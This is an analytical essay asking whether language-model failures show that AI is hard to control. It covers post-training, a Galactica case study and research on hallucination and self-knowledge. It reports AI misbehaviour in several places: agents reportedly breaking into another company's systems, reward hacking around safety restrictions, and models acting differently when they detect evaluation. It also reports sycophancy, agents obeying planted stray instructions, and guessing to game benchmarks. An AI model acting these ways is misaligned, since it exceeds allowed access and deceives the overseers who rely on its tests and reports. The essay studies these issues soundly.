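# Language model unreliability as evidence that AI systems are hard to control

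## The argument from unreliable models to AI that is hard to control

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text to produce more text like it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots built on such models. Companies also sell agents, which use a language model to take a series of actions with software tools. Both chatbots and agents fail in ways that ordinary software does not. They present falsehoods as fact, and users talk them into writing things their developers trained them to refuse. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

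Two groups of critics cite these failures and seem to draw opposite conclusions. One group thinks they show that the technology is too weak to fear, and the other that it is too unruly to trust. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023) observed that both groups expect language models to cause harm, either because the models are too crude or because they are rather capable and hard to control.

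The first group is sceptical of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. The best known is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Others include the computer scientists Ernest Davis, who wrote *Rebooting AI* with Marcus, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction. The second group works on alignment, which means making a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. It includes Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. In *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, cites misbehaving chatbots as early signs of the same danger.

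The camps overlap more than their reputations suggest. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported a talk in which Marcus doubted that language models will ever deliver what their makers promised and complained that "you can't really align them". That complaint is about control, meaning a developer's ability to get a system to do what the developer intends, reliably and in new situations.

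### How developers make a language model, and where they can steer it

Developers first train a language model to estimate which word or piece of a word comes next in a stretch of text. The training procedure adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to make its estimates a little better, and repeats this a very large number of times. The result is a base model, which is trained only to predict text.

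A base model is a poor assistant. According to Millière, it often responds to a factual question by repeating or varying the question, since more questions are a plausible continuation of the text. It has no preference for truth over falsehood. Given the title of a manual on making anthrax at home, it will probably write the manual. At this stage, a developer can steer the model only by choosing its training text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on the programming model Codex, suggested removing buggy and insecure code before training. Choosing the text gives developers only crude control, because nobody can tell from the training text how the finished model will behave.

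Developers do most of the steering in post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. They first train the model on sample requests paired with good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect prompts likely to draw bad answers and have the model write several answers to each, and paid workers compare the answers. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer roughly as the workers would. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score well.

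The score used to train or test a system is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so a system can score well without doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, researchers at the large laboratories worry about a harmful form of it, in which a model could learn to get around safety restrictions if doing so raises its score.

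Developers also give the trained model a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the software places before every user's message. Changing it is quick and requires no new training. But the model receives it as text, just as it receives whatever the user types next. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Millière thinks jailbreaks exploit the same ability that makes language models useful, which is picking up a new task from the prompt alone. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, adds that post-training works on the kinds of input it included, and that a conversation can easily move outside them.

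The last safeguard is a set of filters, separate checks that block some user inputs and model outputs without changing the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. They would have little need to do this if any single safeguard were enough.

### The argument in four steps

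Neither camp always spells out how it gets from a misbehaving chatbot to a claim about future AI. Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. Language models often do what their developers tried to prevent.
2. The developers used the best methods they had.
3. Developers will steer stronger systems by similar methods.
4. So stronger systems will be hard to control.

The argument depends heavily on the word "often" in step 1. Lists of incidents leave out the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so they cannot give a failure rate. Millière regards the alignment problem as unsolved, but grants that chatbots with post-training and a system prompt rarely give clearly harmful answers in ordinary use. He worries about users who keep trying to get one. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000,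 or about 99%. The same model can therefore behave well for nearly everyone and do almost nothing to stop a determined attacker. Whether that counts as failing "often" depends on the harm in question.

Evidence of haste complicates step 2. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good, a small trial group seemed to like the model, and the company launched it. The failure is evidence about OpenAI's decisions as well as its methods. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, criticised both before the New York City Council in October 2026. He said that developers do not know how to keep models from acquiring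 goals of their own and, according to The Korea Times report *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026), that the companies are "extremely reckless". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned with a similar complaint about carelessness, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

Both charges can be true, but the more reckless the companies are, the less their accidents show about what a careful developer could achieve. This matters a good deal for the claim that trained systems are inherently hard to steer. It may matter little for forecasting what will actually happen, since the same companies will presumably build the next systems in the same hurry.

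Marcus would dispute step 3. In *LLMs*, an essay of June 2025, he writes that his best hope is to replace language models with more tractable systems that take human instruction better. If he is right, today's failures belong to a technology that stronger AI will not use. OpenAI also expected to need something new, though for a different reason. Its researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2023 that RLHF depends on people being able to judge a model's work, and so would not carry over to systems much smarter than people. Millière answers that a new design comes with no guarantee either, since so much effort on the present one has fallen short. Step 3 seems fairly likely to hold for the next few generations, because companies still build their leading systems from text prediction and post-training. How far beyond that it holds is unknown.

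Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion depends on the methods working no better on stronger systems than on weak ones. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said that models across the industry become more aligned with each iteration, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* If he is right and the trend continues, step 4 fails.

Some of the people most worried about AI do not base their argument on present failures. The online essay *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* predicts that AI will be easy to shape below some level of capability and dangerous above it, and therefore finds little reassurance in well-behaved models. By the same reasoning, badly behaved models should also be weak evidence about more capable ones, unless their behavior comes as a surprise, which would suggest that AI is hard to shape even below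 that level.

The four steps do not imply that stronger systems will arrive, or indicate when. This largely explains why sceptics and alignment researchers can cite the same list of failures. A system that is hard to control but not very capable is a nuisance, which is roughly what sceptics see. Alignment researchers see the same nuisance and ask what happens when such systems become more capable but are still hard to control.

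### Inability and failure of control

Whether a model's unreliability is evidence that AI is hard to control depends largely on why the model fails. In a capability deficit, the system fails because it cannot do what its developer wants. In a control failure, the system could do what its developer wants, and the developer tried to make it do so, but it fails anyway.

Mitchell's 2025 column in the journal *Science*, whose opening is available from the Lifeboat Foundation as *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, gives an everyday example of a capability deficit. A writer gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which ones to send to a literary agent, but ChatGPT could not open the links. A web browser would have let it read the essays, but better steering would not.

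ChatGPT's next responses are harder to classify. It praised each essay in detail and claimed to be reading every word. The claim was a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. When the writer challenged it, ChatGPT said it had not read the essays, so it was able to produce the true statement. It is less clear whether it could reliably have done so before she objected.

The flattering version of ChatGPT is a clearer example of a control failure. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. The model was capable of criticism, so the flattery was not due to a lack of ability. OpenAI did not want the behaviour and changed the system prompt as a temporary fix. The problem was in how success was measured, because trial users liked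 the flattering responses.

Researchers can measure the two things separately. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary piece of information from the user's request in each of 89 computing tasks. They put that information in a file or another place where the agent would come across it, next to an irrelevant instruction, such as one to create a marker file. Their alignment score multiplies two rates: how often the agent finished the job after seeing the missing information (counting only tasks it could do with full instructions), and how often it did not follow the irrelevant instruction.

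| Model | Original tasks solved | Used the needed information | Ignored the irrelevant instruction | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the most skilled agent in the study but scored below a model that solved fewer than half as many of the original tasks, so skill does not guarantee this kind of alignment. The Claude row complicates the four-step argument, though, because that model is nearly as skilled and mostly does the right thing. The stray instructions were also harmless, and nobody had told the agents to ignore them, so a low score may partly reflect a different guess about what the user would want. A low score also does not show that OpenAI tried to prevent the behaviour and failed.

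*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) provides similar evidence. Fourteen models performed a shopping task about equally well, but they differed almost threefold in how well they worked out which task the user had in mind. On two harder sets of tasks, 39% of the variation between models was independent of skill, so skill could account for more than half.

The distinction matters because a capability deficit tends to shrink as models improve, while a control failure may not. The Codex researchers were looking for problems that better models would not fix and might make worse.

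### Four tests

Four questions help to tell how much any given case adds to the argument:

1. Did the developer try to prevent the behaviour?
2. Could the system have done better?
3. Did the errors serve one end?
4. Did the problem last?

The first two steps of the argument depend on whether the developer tried to prevent the failure, and how hard. A base model that completes the anthrax manual does not show that AI is hard to control, because nobody has yet tried to make it refuse. A failure after months of post-training is much stronger evidence than a failure after a hastily written line in a system prompt.

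A failure is a control failure, rather than inability, if the system could have done better, and the Codex paper gives a way to test this. It defines a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little further training would get the model to do it. It defines a model as misaligned if the model produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. In the paper's test, Codex attempted 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after clean examples, so it was evidently able to write better code. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between the two conditions widened as the models grew.

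That conclusion would not follow if the buggy examples had confused the model so much that it could not do better with them present. The paper mentions this possibility but calls it unlikely, because the training data contained plenty of code with similar bugs. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which reports misaligned behaviour in models trained to contradict their own beliefs, has to rule out something similar, since "a damaged model can read as misaligned on any evaluation". The models' general knowledge stayed within about one point of the baseline, but their ability to follow instructions fell by five to eight points. Cases with no loss of ability at all may be rare.

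Whether a model's failures serve a single end affects what kind of trouble to expect. A model can fail a task ten times in ten different ways, or ten times in the same way. Comparing answers across runs will expose the varied errors but not a consistent one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls the share of error that comes from inconsistency between attempts error-incoherence, and links a high share to something like industrial accidents. Fears of human extinction are mostly about competent failure, the skilled and consistent pursuit of something the developer did not intend. Successful reward hacking is a small example. Both kinds of failure make a system hard to control, but only competent failure involves a system that works steadily against its developer's purpose.

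Persistence matters because the argument is about the future. If a developer removes a fault in the next version and it doesn't return, the developer did manage to steer the model, though late. It is hard to check whether a fault is gone. Vietnam Investment Review, summarising the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, reports that hallucinations have become less common, but also that some models can now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A fault that no longer appears in tests may therefore still occur in real use.

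## Meta's Galactica: false science from a model nobody had steered

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta opened a website where anyone could try Galactica, a language model for scientists. Users soon posted many examples of its invented science on Twitter, and the website closed after three days. Meta had done very little to make Galactica tell the truth, so the episode is weak evidence that AI systems are hard to control.

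### The model and its three days in public

A team of about eight people at Meta built Galactica. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that scientists publish far more than anyone can read, and that search engines only help people find documents. They wanted a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". They trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 83% of these came from 48 million scientific papers, and most of the rest came from computer code and reference works. Only 1% came from the general web.

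Choosing the training text is the one way to steer a model before post-training. The team noted that models trained on unfiltered text may repeat its misinformation, and wanted to know whether training on carefully chosen text would produce a better model. The largest version of Galactica wrote 68% of 434 requested equations correctly, against 49% for the latest GPT-3, and it produced less toxic text than comparable models. Truthfulness improved much less. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, Galactica scored 26%, while an older Meta model called OPT scored 21%. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad training data could not be the only reason language models do poorly on this test.

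The results for citations were also mixed. The team marked every citation in the training text so that a user could ask for a suitable reference at any point in a draft. They then took 1,869 places where real papers cite something and asked the model to name the cited work. It was right 37% of the time, compared with 8% for the best search tool tested. Nearly two times in three, though, it gave a different reference from the original.

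Meta advertised Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", as quoted in the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*. But each output on the website came with the warning "Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text", according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*.

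Users confirmed the warning within hours. Galactica wrote an article on the history of bears in space as readily as one on the speed of light. It attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers and, as Vice reported, linked to nonexistent software repositories. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) report that when they asked it about their own fields, it used the right buzzwords but mixed up related algorithms. It also wrote papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass, yet the website returned nothing for legitimate queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of a word filter.

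Accounts of the withdrawal differ. LeCun tweeted that it was no longer possible "to have some fun by casually misusing it", and added, "Happy?" He wrote in a comment under Gelman's post that the team, distraught at the reaction, had taken the website down, and that Meta's management had not ordered it. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the purpose was to avoid misleading people into using it. The lead author, Ross Taylor, has since hinted at other reasons that he was not sure he could discuss. Meta left the models available to researchers.

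### Whether fluent false science was dangerous

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested Galactica on subjects he knew. He reported that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". In the thread that Silicon Republic quotes, he predicted that such text would slip into real scientific submissions, be hard to detect, and influence how people think. AI Business quotes a related worry, that real researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote and that other scientists would then cite those papers as real.

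In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus was most troubled by the mixture of true and false claims. He opens with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who compared such a mixture to good food blended with dog excrement. The mixture does more harm than constant error, which people learn to ignore, because the false claims sound the same as the true ones and readers have to check everything. Snoswell and Burgess concluded that if only an expert can spot the errors, the tool is no use for explaining things to anyone else.

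LeCun's best reply was that Galactica was meant for experts. He called it a "super predictive keyboard", which suggests what the author of a paper might type next. An author who knows the subject can delete a false suggestion. LeCun compared complaints about the antisemitism and crushed-glass papers to a demand to ban kitchen knives because someone could stab people with them. According to the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, LeCun also pointed out that the mass misuse of language models people had long worried about had largely not happened.

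The keyboard description matches one of the team's plans. They had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build in Galactica as a writing assistant. The description does not match the website or LeCun's own tweet about generating a paper. As The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* reports, LeCun objected that the model was not intended for quick trials, and Ernest Davis answered that the home page should then not invite people to submit titles for encyclopaedia articles. Gelman made a similar point about the hostile prompts, noting that LeCun had said the website was there for people to find weaknesses, and these people had found some. The knife comparison does not answer Black's complaint, since Black had asked ordinary questions about his own field.

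The evidence on harm in November 2022 probably favored LeCun, though it was thin. Nobody showed that Galactica had hurt anyone, but three days was far too short to find out. Black was forecasting what would happen once fluent false science became easy to produce, and that forecast did not depend on Galactica. ChatGPT soon appeared with the same fault and, according to VentureBeat, had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

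Neither side was really arguing about control, which is a separate question from danger. A model can be dangerous because it does exactly what a fraudster asks, or harmless even though it doesn't follow its developer's instructions.

### What Meta had done to prevent the falsehoods

Galactica's only training in how to respond to requests came during pre-training. Taylor and colleagues mixed 358 million tokens of worked tasks, such as questions with answers and articles with summaries, into the main training text, about 0.3% of the total. They called this prompt pre-training and said it was no substitute for instruction tuning, the usual first step of post-training. They left instruction tuning to follow-up work, and their paper describes no RLHF. They also postponed work on verifying the model's outputs, which they considered critical for real products.

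The paper describes a model that learned from scientific literature in its original training. Pineau later told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because Meta had fine-tuned it on scientific literature. Her account could give a different impression, since "fine-tuning" normally means further training of an existing model. In a comment that Willison (2023) republished, Taylor wrote that the team had released a "demo of a base model without checks".

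Meta's whole effort was therefore the selection of training text, the word filter and the warnings. A warning may influence the reader, but it does not steer the model. So Galactica mostly fails the first test, which is whether the developer tried to prevent the behaviour. The TruthfulQA result is a partial exception, because the team hoped that better text would make a better model, and the text made it only slightly more truthful. This is modest evidence that choosing the training text is a weak way to get truthful answers, but it is not evidence about the stronger methods that the team did not use.

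The system could certainly have done better on citations, though it is harder to say whether it could have done better overall. In 2024 Taylor told the researcher Nathan Lambert (Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*) that the team had raised the website's "temperature", a setting that makes a model pick less likely words more often. This improved the prose but made the citations worse. Some of the fake references that shocked users therefore resulted from a setting that the team could have turned back down at once.

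As Ng points out, a model can make up facts and still do well at predicting text, so the article about bears was a success by the standard of Galactica's training. The team put off the further training needed to find out whether Galactica could have declined to write it. Taylor told Lambert he was not sure RLHF would have helped, because people still distrusted Meta over the 2016 election. That is a reason to doubt RLHF would have improved the public reaction, but it has no bearing on whether RLHF would have made the model more truthful.

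Galactica's errors showed no sign of serving a single goal, though the model did have consistent biases. It cited popular papers too often, and Taylor recalled that it sometimes cited a general review when it had no specific paper to cite. Lambert guessed that this came from the training data, which seems likely, since human authors do it too.

The case also can't show whether the problem would have lasted, because Meta's next language model, Llama, was a different model. Meta also changed how it released the model. Researchers had to fill out a form to get Llama, which LeCun said was because of the vitriol over Galactica, but someone leaked it online a week later.

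### Evidence about a company and evidence about a technology

Galactica is much better evidence about Meta's judgement than about whether AI systems are hard to control, because its developers had in effect predicted its behaviour. They had put four disclaimers about hallucination on the website, and the model's documentation, Meta's *Galactica 120B*, has a section on its limitations. The linguist Emily Bender also called the model's behaviour "entirely predictable". The developers misjudged how the public would react to it.

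Taylor has given two explanations for the misjudgement. In the comment that Willison republished, he said that his small team was overstretched and "lost situational awareness", and that they should have known better. He described a more deliberate decision to Lambert. OpenAI had perhaps 200 people working on language models, and his team wanted to be first and thought a premature demo would quickly show them what people asked for. They knew the public might not be ready and took the risk. The two accounts are compatible, since a tired team competing to be first takes more risks. Pineau conceded that Meta "probably misjudged" expectations and had not issued a guide to responsible use. Snoswell and Burgess add that Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team earlier that year, and that the team might have helped avoid the mistake.

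The size of the outcry is a poor measure of how bad the model was. Ng suspected that a more trusted company would have had more leeway. Stability AI had released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with few safeguards and met little criticism.

A company judged badly if a more careful one would have acted differently with the same model. Ng suggested limited-access trials before a public release, which would probably have spared Meta the affair but would not have made Galactica's output more accurate. Evidence that language models are hard to control would have to come from a careful developer who tried to control one and failed, and Galactica's developers had not yet tried to control theirs.

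Commentators nevertheless made both claims from the same facts. A cartoon on the blog AI Weirdness shows a company boasting of a sophisticated robot that descends stairs effortlessly. When the robot slides down backwards and then sits motionless, the company asks what anyone expected from cardboard. The joke is about the advertising, and it would work equally well if good robots existed. The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* called language models "fundamentally unsuited" to tasks where accuracy matters and said Meta and LeCun had no idea how to fix them. That may have been a fair guess in 2022, but evidence for it had to come from models whose developers had worked on the problem.

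Later discussions of the case sometimes mix the two claims. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes a press report that blames both Meta's hubris and the severe limitations of language models. Lambert and VentureBeat mostly treat the case as a lesson in how to release a model, and Lambert thinks the backlash was overblown.

For people worried about more powerful AI, the company's conduct is the more useful part of this case. A small team in a race with a larger competitor knew its model had a serious fault and released it anyway. The release caused Meta some embarrassment. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT with the same fault, which it acknowledged in its announcement, and ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing services ever. Other companies are unlikely to have concluded that they should delay a release until the model stops inventing things.

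## Invented facts: inability or failure of control

OpenAI has worked much harder than Meta did with Galactica to stop its models from inventing facts, but they still do. Under the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025), by three OpenAI researchers and a Georgia Tech computer scientist, tries to explain why models keep breaking this rule. It argues that training on text makes some false statements statistically unavoidable at first, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing.

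When DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The question was not designed to trick the model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that hallucinations also occur in response to harmless requests, so they are a reliability problem even when no one is attacking the model.

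DeepSeek-V3 could not supply the correct date, which was an understandable capability deficit, but the answers it gave instead are harder to classify. "I don't know" would have been true, and the request practically invited it. Whether the model could have answered that way depends on whether anything in it distinguished dates it had learned from dates it was making up.

### Why predicting text produces false facts

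Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that is easier than writing true statements, which is recognising them. Take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random, and sort the true from the false. A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The sorter accepts a statement if its probability is above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible false statements) and rejects it otherwise. The paper proves that

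error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements and E the number of false ones. V/E is small for birthdays, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of accepted statements in the model's output and their share in the training text. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A model with a small δ is calibrated in this weak sense.

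The inequality holds because the sorter can make only two kinds of mistake, and both lead the model to write false statements. The sorter accepts a false statement only when the model gives it a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes write it. Now suppose the sorter rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. About a tenth of a calibrated model's output will then also consist of rejected statements. Few of those are true, and the model gives each true one a tiny probability, so nearly all of that tenth is false.

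Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that make correct spelling easy to recognise, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares the problem to learning from photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but however skilled it becomes, it can't work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

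For facts of this kind, the paper estimates the error rate from the share that appear exactly once in the training text, using a method from Alan Turing. If someone reads 1,000 statements of people's birthdays and 200 are about people mentioned only once, the method estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people not yet mentioned. A calibrated model has learned what a birthday statement looks like and will produce them for such people too, but it has no way to get the date right. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It can learn a birthday that appears many times, such as Einstein's.

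The calculation assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, so real models should do worse. It extends a 2024 result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 result counts as a fact anything that the source of the training documents might contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from false ones at the outset, which is closer to what people mean by hallucination.

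The proof applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for those models. A base model could avoid inventing birthdays by writing "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, but it would then predict that text less well. Post-training doesn't require the model to keep matching the text. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, did calculations and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would not be much use. The proof therefore explains why developers start with a model that makes things up, but not why the model still does so after post-training.

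### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks, that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but graders following its instructions may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a mostly decent answer with invented details.

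Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that has probability p of being right expects p points from answering and none from abstaining. Guessing therefore pays whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. The paper's remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and give zero for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then

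p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer.

OpenAI's post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on more than half of them, while o4-mini answered nearly all. The last three columns below show what each would score per 100 questions under different penalties, with a program that always abstains for comparison.

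| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than the newer model. For every hundred questions, it answered 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting a twentieth of a point per error would be enough to reverse the ranking. With a full point deducted per error, the newer model would also do badly, scoring lower than if it had answered nothing. Comparing the models this way is a little unfair, because nobody had told either one that errors would lose points.

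The incentive is real, but the paper does not measure how much of the problem it causes. The paper also claims that only changing the leading benchmarks can fix the problem, but OpenAI's own figures count against this. The benchmarks had not changed when OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, yet its error rate on SimpleQA was about a third of o4-mini's. A developer can evidently choose to give up a little accuracy for far fewer falsehoods.

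This affects how much hallucination supports the four-step argument, whose second step is that developers used the best methods they had. If OpenAI chose models partly by a score that rewards guessing, it was aiming for honesty in its written rules but for test results in its choice of models. The guessing would be a mild form of reward hacking, but it would also be the foreseeable result of a poor measure. That is weaker evidence that the technology is hard to control than a failure by a developer who had measured the right thing. However, OpenAI has an interest in blaming industry-wide scoring, which a committee could change.

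### What models can tell about their own ignorance

A penalty for wrong answers only helps if the model can estimate whether its answer is right. The same calibration that leads a base model to write false birthdays can provide this estimate. If the model spreads its probability over hundreds of dates, the low probability of each one is a sign that any date it gives is probably wrong.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mostly on base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. A model is well calibrated if the answers it rates as 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, bigger models were better calibrated than small ones, and the largest came close to this standard. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy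 and calibration worse.

For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then asked it for the probability that the answer was true. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, and did so better when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the same question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. Models trained to do this on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and programming problems they could solve, but their probabilities on these new tasks were poorly calibrated.

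The model in that last experiment may only have learned which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues tried to check this by having two models of about equal ability, trained on different text, predict both their own success and each other's. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own. The effect was small, so much of what looks like self-knowledge may be a general sense of difficulty. That would still be quite useful to a developer who only wants the model to abstain at the right moments.

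They also looked briefly at models after RLHF. These seemed badly calibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment largely corrected this on several tests. At least in those models, post-training seems to have distorted the information about uncertainty without destroying it.

Three years later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for this information inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built a partial copy of the model out of "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or a rhyme. They used the copy to guess which features influence which others, then checked the guesses by turning features up or down in the original model.

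Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompted without chat formatting so that it behaved like a base model, completed a sentence by giving "pickleball" as the sport played by someone named Michael Batkin. Asked the same thing as an assistant, it responded with an apology that it had no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When the question is about somebody familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

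Adjusting the features changed the answers roughly as this account predicts. When the researchers strengthened the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Underspecified".

Their most useful example for the question of control is a mistake the model made without their intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who had worked on the study. For Karpathy, some of the "known" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Apparently, the name was familiar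 enough to make the model answer as if it had the information.

This is good evidence that the model had some mechanism for withholding an answer, and that the mechanism can misfire. But if the explanation were complete, turning up the "unknown name" features would have made the model refuse the question about Jordan, and it did not. The researchers also often had to turn features up or down far beyond their natural range. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes.

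More recent models also hold usable information of this kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of OpenAI's paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. This reduced errors in all four models with no further training, but it also reduced the number of correct answers, so a company that adopted it would get a lower score on a benchmark that counts only accuracy.

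Reasoning at length before answering may also help, but it does not guarantee caution. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than the company's ordinary models, perhaps because they could work out when they did not know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of the time.

### The case that models cannot do better

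Marcus wrote in June 2025 that language models "don't know what they don't know". He was discussing the chatbot that had falsely claimed to have read a writer's essays, which he said was just putting words together in context. He has also long argued that these systems lack a world model, an internal account of the things in the world and how they relate, against which a program could check a claim. If he is right, hallucination is entirely a capability deficit, because a model that cannot check a claim cannot withhold it for being false.

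The experiments on self-knowledge are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view. A model with no information about its own ignorance could not have produced the calibration that Kadavath and colleagues measured, and no internal switch could have made a model call Batkin a chess player when it had previously treated the name as unknown. There is also some evidence that models use stored facts to produce answers. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

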